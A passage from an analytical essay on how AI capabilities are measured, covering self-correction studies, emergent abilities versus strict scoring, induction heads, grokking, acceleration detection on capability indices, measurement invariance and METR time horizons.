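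This supports part of the view that awareness changes a mind, since step-by-step reasoning depends on having thoughts in a usable form. But the effect is limited, because much of what the model does carries on unchanged. The model also seems to have had access to its thoughts before it could reflect on them. Dehaene and Naccache note that it already had this workspace after its initial training on text, but seemed to monitor itself only after later training turned it into an assistant.

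Awareness may be all-or-nothing in one respect. In the human brain, a faint image either enters the workspace or dies away, with little in between, and Dehaene and Naccache describe some signs of the same switching in Claude. But this switching concerns whether a single thought enters at a given moment, and systems can still differ by degree in how much they can be aware of.

### Checking one's own work

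A system that notices its own mistakes ought to make fewer of them. How many fewer depends on how often checking repairs a wrong answer and how often it spoils a right one. If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *f* the share of wrong answers that checking fixes, and *b* the share of right answers that it spoils, then:

accuracy after checking = a + (1 − a)f − ab

If a model is right 80% of the time, and checking its answers fixes 20% of the wrong ones but spoils 5% of the right ones, checking gains nothing, because it fixes four answers in every hundred and spoils another four. At 95% accuracy, checking helps only if the rate of fixing is more than 19 times the rate of spoiling, so a more accurate system has to be better at recognising its own errors.

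*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) gives average results for several models that criticised and then revised their own answers.

| Test | First answer | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 79.96% | 81.06% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.46% | 91.74% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 75.12% | 81.77% |
| Hard science questions (GPQA) | 18.56% | 40.69% |

For competition mathematics, this means revision fixed at least 27% of the wrong answers. The gain on science questions looks the most impressive but is the hardest to interpret. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing should give 25%, and a first score below that suggests that something other than poor reasoning lowered the models' scores.

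Other results are less encouraging. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) reviews evidence that models often fail to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, sometimes get worse when they try, and have more trouble finding errors than fixing them. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports Tsui's finding that 14 models without special training in reasoning failed to correct an average of 64.5% of errors in their own output, although they could correct the same errors when someone else seemed to have made them. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compared models with people and found that, on questions with a definite answer, the models mostly produced a fresh attempt instead of improving the old one, which suggests why revision may achieve so little.

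Models trained to reason at length check themselves as they go. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), phrases such as "let's check" became more common during one kind of training as accuracy in mathematics rose, though this doesn't prove that the checking caused the improvement. Asking such a model to check again may still help. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), one reasoning model's score rose from 74.00% to 78.32% on a test of telling causes from correlations, but the paper does not present the gain as statistically established. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) also describes evidence that long reasoning can improve a model's performance while making it worse at judging whether it is right.

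In all these experiments, we can measure the gain from self-checking in the same units as any other improvement. A gain of a few points on a mathematics test counts the same whether it comes from checking or from a larger model.

### Reflection in degrees

Most of this evidence suggests that the capacity for introspection comes in degrees. Lindsey says that introspective awareness, as he defines it, is not binary, since a system may be aware of only some of its states and only in some situations. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), models with about one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) did no better than chance at detecting injections. Models with two to three billion detected them reliably, and performance generally improved with size beyond that.

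A model may not show all of the capacity it has. In the study that traced the two-stage process, removing the part of the model's activity that makes it refuse requests raised its rate of detecting injections from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from zero to 7.3%. A low score may therefore reflect a model's trained habit of denying that it has thoughts.

Self-knowledge can also appear fairly suddenly. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a model to make choices for invented characters, such as one buying a washing machine. Each character gave hidden weights to price, noise and other features. The researchers then asked the model to state these weights, which it had not been trained to do. They measured both abilities, choosing and reporting, as correlations.

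| Point in training | Choices match the hidden weights | Stated weights match its own choices |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could describe how it was choosing. Its descriptions then improved greatly while its choices improved only a little, so in this case a large gain in self-knowledge came without a comparable gain in skill. Atkinson and colleagues found signs that the difference lay in where the network stored the weights. When they made a smaller model store them in its earlier layers, it also became much better at reporting them.

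The injection experiments provide the clearest case of a system gaining an ability it had lacked. Before its assistant training, the open model with the two-stage process claimed to detect a thought on 42.3% of trials with no injection, and no more often on trials with one. It could tell the two kinds of trial apart only after that training. The argument from novelty to non-comparability needs this kind of change for its first step, but the later steps do not follow. Both versions of the model can take the same tests in mathematics, coding and language, and developers routinely compare their results to see whether the training has helped.

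## Do AI abilities appear suddenly, or do the tests make it look so?

The open model that could detect injected concepts gained this ability between two stages of its training. Researchers have reported many other abilities that one AI model lacked and the next one had. These reports are the best modern evidence for the view that intelligence changes suddenly, but a score can jump either because the ability improved quickly or because the scoring method makes steady progress look sudden.

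### Abilities that came with size

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) started the dispute by listing dozens of emergent abilities. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a graph, performance stays close to random guessing as models grow, then rises well above it.

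On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, for example, the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, although some had far more training than others. The version with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10²² operations to train, did much better. Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as much computation to show the same jump. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, models trained with around 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better.

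In another test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when it saw only one worked example. Its developers suspected a flaw in its basic design and suggested training a model of a different type. Google later built PaLM, a model of the same general type as GPT-3 with three times as many parameters, and it beat chance, so a different type of model wasn't necessary.

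Wei and colleagues thought the model size at which an ability appears could vary. Better training data, for example, might bring it out in a smaller model. They also noticed that strict scoring could hide gradual progress. On six of the tests, small models improved at predicting the right answer while their scores stayed near zero.

### Ten steps and no partial credit

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that abilities seem to appear suddenly mainly because of strict marking. Suppose an answer takes ten steps and earns credit only if all ten are correct. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes on different steps are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

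| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of correct steps | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

Suppose a task has ten steps and a strict score counts it as correct only if every step is right. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 50% to 80% adds an average of three correct steps but only 11 percentage points to the strict score. Raising it from 90% to 99% adds less than one correct step but 55 points. A short test makes the jump look even more sudden. A model with a 0.1% chance of getting each question right will get nothing right on a 100-question test about nine times in ten, so it will seem unable to do the task at all.

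Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. Performance jumped suddenly with model size when they marked each answer as simply right or wrong, but improved smoothly when they counted the wrong digits in the same answers. By adding more test questions, they also found that even the smallest models scored above chance under the stricter marking.

Schaeffer and colleagues then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from which many of the reported abilities came. More than 92% of the abilities that another researcher had labelled emergent appeared under only two marking rules. One rule required an exact match, and the other gave full marks if the model assigned the highest probability to the correct option and no marks otherwise. They also produced apparent leaps in networks that process images, where they knew of no earlier reports of such leaps,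 by choosing stricter marking rules.

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The evidence for this sweeping claim had a weak point, because the researchers searched BIG-Bench for possible cases with a formula that easily misses a leap that follows some gradual improvement. The formula divides the total rise in scores by the typical step from one model to the next. Five models that score 5, 6, 7, 8 and 90 get a value of 85, but four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 get only 8.5, although the last of them is 70 points ahead of the one before.

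Strict marking also suits many purposes. A bank transfer goes to the wrong account if even one digit of the account number is wrong. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks sudden under pass-or-fail marking but gradual under a finer measure. The answer depends on which ability we mean. A model may improve steadily at getting a single digit right while its ability to get the whole number right rises steeply.

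People who use AI notice the second kind. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both released in late 2025, were only incrementally better than earlier models but had crossed "an invisible capability line", beyond which many harder coding problems became solvable. Yann Dubois of OpenAI similarly says that recent progress feels sudden because models made fewer errors at each step and so became reliable enough to be useful (interview published by thetranscriptdesk as *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*).

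### What strict marking leaves unexplained

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that some leaps remain under a finer measure, so the way tests are scored does not explain every leap. They compared models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) during its initial training. A loss of 2.2 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 11%, and a loss of 2.0 means about 14%.

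"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" reports how more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, did on 12 tests after training on the same collection of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whether they were small models trained for longer or large ones trained for less time. This explains why there is no fixed size at which an ability appears.

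On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which were exams and mathematics problems in the two languages, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues then remeasured the two exams, replacing pass-or-fail marking with the probability that a model gave to the right option. That probability also stayed flat until loss reached the same point. Below that loss, performance improved gradually, so they found a change in the rate of improvement, not a jump.

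One of their finer measures, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold. It adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. A model that knows nothing about a four-option question scores 0.75 if it gives each option 25%, but 1.02 on average if it puts 70% on a random option and 10% on each of the others. If it moves from the 70% guess to equal probabilities, its score improves by more than a quarter, although it has learned nothing about the subject. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to show that LaMDA's leaps disappeared under a smoother measure, so some of the smooth progress they saw may have come from the model losing unjustified confidence.

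Averaging can also create sudden jumps in test scores. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a test may mix easy and hard questions, and that scores on the two may change differently as models grow. In the invented example below, half the questions are easy and half are hard. Mid-sized models do worse on the easy questions than smaller models do, perhaps because they have begun to overcomplicate them.

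| Model, from smallest to largest | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 4 | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 70% |

Skill at hard questions rose by ten points with each model, but someone who saw only the last column would think progress began with the fourth.

By late 2026, the dispute had a fairly clear result. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, review the later work and conclude that the choice of measure explains some reported cases but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures, in a model's loss on individual examples and in its internal activity. They still don't know which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a change in the model's internal mechanism.

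### New mechanisms under a smooth curve

The best-understood new mechanism in language models is the induction head. An attention head is a part of the network that retrieves relevant information from earlier text. An induction head finds the last place where the current words occurred and predicts that the same text will follow. If a story has mentioned "Aunt Petronella" and the word "Aunt" appears again, an induction head makes "Petronella" a likely next word, even if the name never appeared in training.

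As Barez and colleagues recount, Catherine Olsson and her colleagues tracked models through training to see when this mechanism formed. At first the models relied on how common each token was and gained nothing from the earlier text. Induction heads then formed in a short period, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The researchers measured how much a model gains from having more earlier text by comparing its loss at the 500th token of a passage with its loss at the 50th. This gain rose sharply in the same period, while overall loss showed only a small bump.

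Olsson's group also tested whether induction heads caused the gain. These heads normally need two layers of the network to work together. When the researchers changed the design so that one layer was enough, single-layer models learned to use earlier text, which they otherwise never did. In deeper models, the new design made the gain come earlier in training. These results are hard to explain unless induction heads produced the ability.

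Overall loss barely changes when a model suddenly learns one skill, because it averages over everything the model has to predict. Zhao describes a simple theory in which a model learns separate skills one after another, starting with the most common. Suppose there are 1,000 skills, each responsible for 0.1% of the loss, and the model learns each one instantly. Average loss then falls in a thousand steps too small to see, while the score on a test of any single skill jumps from zero to full marks. A smooth curve of average loss is therefore poor evidence that the model learns each skill gradually.

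Many gradual changes can also produce a sudden one. In a controlled setting, Aaditya Singh and colleagues found that many attention heads slowly became induction heads and that their contributions added up, although the model's overall performance changed sharply. Zhao describes mathematically how small gains can combine. When pairs of facts in a large collection are linked at random, almost all the facts sit in tiny clusters as long as each has fewer than one link on average. Once the average reaches 1.5 links, a single cluster contains about 58% of them. If a task requires moving from fact to fact along the links, a model that adds links at a steady pace might fail at it for a long time and then improve quickly.

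The other well-studied case is grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has learned its training examples. The usual task is clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Researchers train a small network on some of the possible sums and test it on the rest. It soon gets all the training sums right but does no better than chance on the others. After much more training, its accuracy on the unseen sums rises steeply. Its loss on them also drops steeply, so pass-or-fail marking can't explain the rise.

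Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed networks that had gone through this change. Such a network memorises answers at first, but by the end of training it uses a trigonometric method, in effect treating each number as an angle on a circle and adding the angles. The researchers measured how much of this method was in place at earlier points in training and found that it had grown gradually while accuracy on unseen sums stayed flat. Accuracy rose once the method was complete and the network had got rid of what it had memorised.

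Vikrant Varma and colleagues explain grokking as a competition between memorising and the general method. Training penalises large parameters, and the general method eventually needs smaller ones. They predicted that a network could also switch back from the general method to memorising if it continued training on too few examples, and they then observed this in experiments.

Grokking resembles Teilhard's picture of thought, in which slow, hidden growth ends in a visible change of state. But researchers give the network the same test before and after the change, so they can still compare the two states. It is uncertain how much we can learn about large models from grokking. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all the clear examples come from narrow tasks such as arithmetic, and that nobody has shown that the numerical results carry over to training large language models.

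Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a sudden change in a model learning ordinary language. They trained a small, 3.6-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to write Shakespeare one character at a time. During training, they sampled its writing and separated real words found in the plays from non-words. Between the 230th and 250th passes through the text, the statistics of the real words changed abruptly. At about the same time, the average length of these words rose from 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The same happened in all five runs, while the loss curves stayed smooth.

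Hong and Hong count a word as real only if every letter is right, so their measures can still have the scoring problem, although they believe the measures avoid it by being continuous. If a model gets each letter of "you" right half the time, it writes the whole word one time in eight. At 90% per letter, it succeeds 73% of the time. Steady progress with letters would therefore also make words appear quickly. They examined only what the network wrote, not its inner workings. Their results are good evidence that a loss curve may not show a change in a model's writing, but much weaker evidence of a new mechanism than the work on induction heads provides.

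### Reasoning models and the search for accelerations

Reasoning models are the most important new method since those early disputes. Researchers already knew by 2022 that large models did better at mathematics when a prompt led them to write out their steps. Developers later trained models to do this well and gave them more computing power for it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in the *International AI Safety Report* that the extra computing power has led to especially large gains on complex reasoning. The ten-step example would lead us to expect this, since making fewer slips helps most when an answer takes many steps.

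If reasoning models had brought a series of jumps, we should see them in the Epoch Capabilities Index, the common scale for AI models described earlier. The table shows Epoch AI's scores for the record holders over about eleven months, all reasoning models.

| Model | Released | Score | Gain over previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.63 | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.06 | 2.43 |
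| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.51 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.00 | 2.49 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.29 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.06 | 2.77 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.07 | 2.01 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.22 | 1.15 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.55 | 2.33 |

The record rose by almost 14 points, with no single gain as large as three. Epoch AI's range of uncertainty for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.28 to 155.05, which is wider than any of those gains. These gains show no sign of a jump, but the record might still be rising faster than before.

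Ho and colleagues built a method for detecting such a change of rate. It fits two straight lines to the record scores, joined at whichever date gives the best fit, and reports an acceleration if the second line is steep enough compared with the first. They tested it on simulated histories of AI progress, where they knew the true rate. When progress doubled in speed and the scores were moderately noisy, the method detected the change within two or three months.

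It also raised many false alarms. In invented histories with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on how noisy the scores were and how long they had been tracked. If a real acceleration happened in one period out of five and the method never missed one, an alarm would still be right only about 40% of the time. The researchers therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look further, not as proof.

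On the real data, the best join was in April 2024. Progress on their scale was 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. The ratio, 1.95, fell just short of the doubling they had decided to look for. A separate measure, the length of task that models can complete, also sped up. It had been doubling every seven months and began to double every four months at some point in 2024. The agreement is reassuring, but both measures rely on many of the same models and similar kinds of task, so both could share an error.

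Reasoning models also came slightly too late to explain the speedup in April 2024, since OpenAI released the first of them that September. One of them, o1-mini, has an estimated capability of 2.16 in Ho's data, compared with 1.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June. At the rate before April 2024, that gain would have taken a year, but it took three months, so AI Impacts' method would count it as a jump of about nine months. Capability probably made a small jump when reasoning models arrived and then grew faster, though the speedup may have begun before them.

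Saying that progress has become faster assumes a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains, as Chalmers's fixed step δ does. A sharp bend depends less on the choice of scale than a gradual speed-up does. Suppose a score rises by 1 a year until it reaches 10, and by 2 a year after that. If we square every score, it rises by about 20 a year just before the bend and about 40 just after, so the pace still doubles. A score that grows by 10% a year keeps speeding up, but its logarithm rises in a straight line, so whether that kind of progress is accelerating depends on which of the two we plot.

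Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted results held back from the fitting. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which was driven by reasoning models.

Different measures can still disagree about the latest models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd compares Epoch AI's index with one that Anthropic compiles. His best guess is that they differ because Anthropic's contains more coding and long computer tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top end of Epoch AI's.

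Todd also mentions a reason to expect the length of task that models can complete to rise ever faster. A model that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to keep going for months. Suppose a model makes an error on 1% of steps, and any uncorrected error ruins the task. It has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. If it learns to fix nine in ten of its errors, it has an even chance of completing one of about 690 steps. A single improvement in self-correction could therefore look like a large jump on this measure.

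### Leaps in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in hacking ability. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence and found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws. It was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

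This was a jump, but a small one in a single ability. An attack usually needs several steps and fails if any of them fails, so giving credit only for complete attacks may account for part of the jump. Seven months is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial jump, but the group developed that threshold for technologies such as ships and explosives, which often improved slowly. Losing seven months of preparation is still serious for someone who has to repair software before attackers can exploit it.

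The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Each project passes or fails as a whole, so we should expect the scoring to exaggerate the rise in ability. Suppose every project has ten parts that all have to be good enough. An agent that succeeds on 2.5% of projects then gets each part right 69% of the time. A success rate of 21% corresponds to getting each part right 86% of the time, and a rate of 41.3% corresponds to 92%. On this assumption, the 20-point gap between Fable 5.2 and the other two models comes from a gain of about six points on each part.

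The underlying progress is still very fast, since the failure rate on each part falls by almost three-quarters in 13 months. But these figures can be explained without a jump. They can't show a change in the rate of progress either, because that would take a series of scores from before and after the change, preferably with partial credit.

AI's mathematical results in autumn 2026 surprised people more than any benchmark score. In October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, takes exponentially long to solve. OpenAI released an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

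Graded benchmarks had shown that models were improving but not how close these results were. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues report, leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and the Epoch index was still rising steadily. But benchmark questions have known answers and fairly short solutions, so a good model soon gets nearly all of them right. If a model's accuracy on each step of an argument goes from 99% to 99.9%, its score on a test of single steps rises by less than one point, which most people would ignore, but its chance of completing a proof that needs 500 correct steps in a row rises from 0.7% to 61%.

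The refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis provide some evidence that models crossed a threshold through general improvement. Anthropic posted a refutation and reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. OpenAI released its refutation ten days later. Two companies are more likely to solve the same famous problem in the same month if their models have been improving in parallel than if one of them has made a freak discovery.

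This suggests that the proofs seemed sudden mainly because of scoring, since an open problem allows no partial credit. But that explanation is incomplete, because a proof also needs ideas, and a model that makes no mistakes may still fail to find an approach that works. If AI had become much better at finding ideas in 2026, tests made of already solved problems might not have shown it.

The last case concerns pretraining loss, which has no pass mark, so scoring cannot explain it. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of how well its successive models predicted the company's own code after their initial training. From these figures, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculated in *Interpreting a Recent Acceleration in Pretraining Loss* that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling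 laws, which relate loss to model size and the amount of training, would have suggested a slowdown.

This is a large change of rate, since a year at the new pace brings as much improvement as seven years did before. The figures cover only one company's models and one kind of text, and a company could lower this loss by training on more code that resembles its own, without making its models better at much else. We also can't tell from the figures whether the models work in a new way, since a better training method could help them learn the same mechanisms as before, only faster.

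In Du's results, some abilities stay at the level of guessing until loss falls to a certain point, and then begin to improve. If loss also falls seven times faster on other kinds of text, models should reach these points in quicker succession, and several abilities may start to improve in the time that one used to take.

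## Do old measures still work after a new method arrives?

A faster rise in scores is evidence of a faster rise in ability only if the tests still measure what they measured before. A new training method could change what they measure, because models might start reaching their answers in ways the test designers never considered.

### Equal scores with different meanings

Suppose two classes take the same maths test and both average 7 out of 10. The first class worked out the answers, but the second had seen the questions a week earlier and memorised most of the answers. When the teacher changes the numbers in every question, the first class still averages 7 and the second drops to 2. The original test measured reasoning in the first class and recall in the second, so the equal scores did not mean the classes were equally good at maths.

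A test has measurement invariance when it measures the same thing, in the same units, in two groups. Statisticians usually check this with a simple model: score = intercept + loading × ability. The loading is the number of points each unit of ability adds, and the intercept is the expected score when ability is at the zero of its scale.

The most basic requirement is that the same questions reflect the same abilities in both groups. The two classes don't meet this requirement, and according to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, scores cannot be compared at all in that case. A test that meets the requirement can still fail in the two ways below.

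| Problem | Group A's score | Group B's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loadings differ | 20 + 10 × ability | 20 + 5 × ability | A gain of ten points means one unit of ability in A and two in B |
| Intercepts differ | 20 + 10 × ability | 40 + 10 × ability | Someone in B scores 20 points more than an equally able person in A |

Even human intelligence test scores can be hard to compare across generations. Scores rose through much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect, but *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* reports that the tests often lack measurement invariance over time, meaning that the relationship between scores and abilities changes. We therefore can't assume that people who outscored their grandparents just had more of the same ability.

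Tests designed for people can fail badly on language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a study in which Dorner and colleagues gave three models a standard personality questionnaire. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not fall into the five traits that the questionnaire finds in people. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) concludes that either the test is flawed or personality works differently in models, if models have personalities at all.

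A habit of agreeing does not help on a maths test, so these results are a reason to check tests of ability, but they don't show that those tests have the same problem. We can check by comparing which benchmarks are hard for reasoning models and which are hard for older ones. If a benchmark measures the same thing in both groups, its difficulty relative to other benchmarks should be about the same when estimated separately for each group. If it is much easier than the other benchmarks for reasoning models but not for older ones, no single difficulty value will fit both groups.

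### Krakauer's rise and fall of a general factor

A new method might also change how benchmarks correlate. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute looked for such a change in the scores on 14 benchmarks of 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half the scores were missing, so he could test only the 28 correlations among eight of the benchmarks. All 28 were positive, and they averaged 0.82.

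Krakauer then sorted the models by release date and analysed four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and coding. For each period he calculated the first principal component, as Burnham did with Epoch AI's benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Variation captured by first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
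| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Reasoning models arrived at the start of the last period. Krakauer attributes the whole pattern to developers first all using larger networks and more data, which improved everything at once, and then starting to specialise.

The last period has only four models, too few for a significance test, as Krakauer acknowledges. Even if the four benchmarks had nothing in common, the first component would explain roughly 60% of the variance among four models by chance. The 64% figure is therefore almost no evidence about whether reasoning models weakened the general factor.

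The earlier fall is somewhat better supported. When Krakauer added GPQA, the set of hard science questions, the first component fell from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods, with seven models in each. But both periods came before reasoning models, so some other change must have caused it.

Pooling the models hides these differences. As models were added to the pool, the first component never explained less than 90% of the variance on the four benchmarks, mainly because early models did badly on all four and later ones did well. Krakauer removed the trend over time from the five-benchmark data, and the first component still explained 77%, well above the 40% to 60% typical of human test scores.

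He also subtracted the general component and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, which he interprets as trade-offs between abilities. Much of this pattern results from the subtraction itself. The five benchmarks count almost equally in the general component, so each model's remaining scores add up to about zero, and a model with a high remaining score on one benchmark must have low ones on others. This alone would make the average correlation about −0.25, and he found −0.24. The correlations between individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with hard science at 0.59, and school mathematics with coding at 0.53.

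If the general factor kept weakening, new models would still outrank old ones on almost any test. But the ranking of models released in the same month would depend more on how we weighted the tests, and a single index would be less useful to a buyer choosing between them. A weaker general factor would not mean that models had become less capable. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* found a similar pattern in Austria, where people scored higher on tests between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between abilities weakened.

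### Four axes for people and models

The relative difficulty of tasks differs far more between people and models than from one model to another. ARC-AGI is easier than GPQA for most people but harder for many models. This is a clear failure of measurement invariance, which is why researchers moved from one axis to four when they added human groups to the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Their model gives each test-taker four abilities and each benchmark a weight for each ability. The expected score depends on the weighted sum of abilities minus the benchmark's difficulty. Suppose a person has 3 units of puzzle-solving ability and 0 of science ability, while an AI has 0 and 3. A puzzle test that weights puzzle-solving at 0.9 and science at 0.1 gives the person a weighted sum of 2.7 and the AI 0.3. A science test with the weights swapped gives them 0.3 and 2.7, so the equation can now reproduce both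 rankings.

The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks that depend most on each. Their estimates date from late August 2026.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other abstract puzzles | Probably ahead of average people, behind experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, chemistry, biology, research mathematics | Ahead of every human group |
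| Agentic capabilities | Freelance projects, long software tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older language tests | Behind people, but no frontier model took these tests |

Models outscore people on science tests partly because they remember more. Skilled generalists scored 22% on the hardest version of GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing. On a set of chemistry questions, experts scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. A chemist who would have to look up half the answers may still be better than the model at running a laboratory.

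The bigger weakness is that the scores, which fill only 6% of the table, do not determine a single set of axes. At first, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets. Assuming that experts match or beat other people at every skill was not enough to fix this, so the researchers also assumed that each new release in a family of models probably improves on the last.

All ten runs then agreed on the axes, but four placed the human groups differently from the other six and fitted the scores equally well. In those four, the best models were still below the average person on puzzles and close to passing every human group on long practical tasks. The analysis is good evidence that one axis is too few, but much weaker evidence about where people stand on each of the four axes.

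### Order without distances

We may know which of two systems is better without knowing how much better. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that every current measure of AI capability has this limitation. The shape of a progress graph, whether straight, flattening or rising sharply, is meaningful only if equal distances on the vertical axis represent equal gains in capability, which requires an interval scale.

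If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but nobody would say 50% better. Lewis points out that even an accurately measured score can mislead us about the size of a difference in ability. A stopwatch records a footballer's speed almost perfectly, and faster players are better at football, other things being equal, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football. Speed only has to be loosely related to skill to give a rough ranking of players, but it would have to match skill almost exactly to show how much better one player is than another.

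The Epoch index seems to avoid this problem, because a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. Lewis objects that its equal steps come from the S-shaped curve connecting capability with scores, which Epoch's researchers assumed rather than discovered. The table shows how far above a benchmark's difficulty a model would be under two different assumptions about this curve, in units where the step from a score of 50% to 73% counts as one.

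| Score on the benchmark | S-shaped curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 1 | 1 |
| 88% | 2 | 1.7 |
| 95% | 3 | 2.0 |

Four successive models with these scores would show steady progress on the curve and a sharp slowdown on the line. We can't tell from the data which is right. Lewis notes that a straight line, cut off at the top and bottom, fitted the scores about as well as the curve when Epoch's researchers tried it.

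The choice of curve matters less for the whole index than for one benchmark, because a model that has nearly mastered one test will be in the middle of the range on another. Lewis accepts that a different curve would mostly change small gaps and leave the overall pattern intact. But the index also assumes that the curve has the same shape for every benchmark, apart from its position and steepness. Without that assumption, we can use the scores only to rank the models.

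### The same progress on METR's clock

METR uses a unit that everyone understands. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then records which of them a model completes. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it has an even chance of success. The equation, as Lewis gives it, is:

chance of success = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here h is the model's horizon, t is the time the task takes people, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as before. If α is 1 and the logarithm is base 2, a model with a one-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, 27% for a two-hour task and 12% for a four-hour task.

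This is Epoch's equation with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. A steady rise in log h means that h itself keeps doubling. Lewis calculates that every six percentage points on METR's tasks correspond to about one doubling of the horizon. Suppose the best models gain six points every four months:

| Month | Tasks completed | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 1 hour |
| 4 | 46% | 2 hours |
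| 8 | 52% | 4 hours |
| 12 | 58% | 8 hours |
| 16 | 64% | 16 hours |

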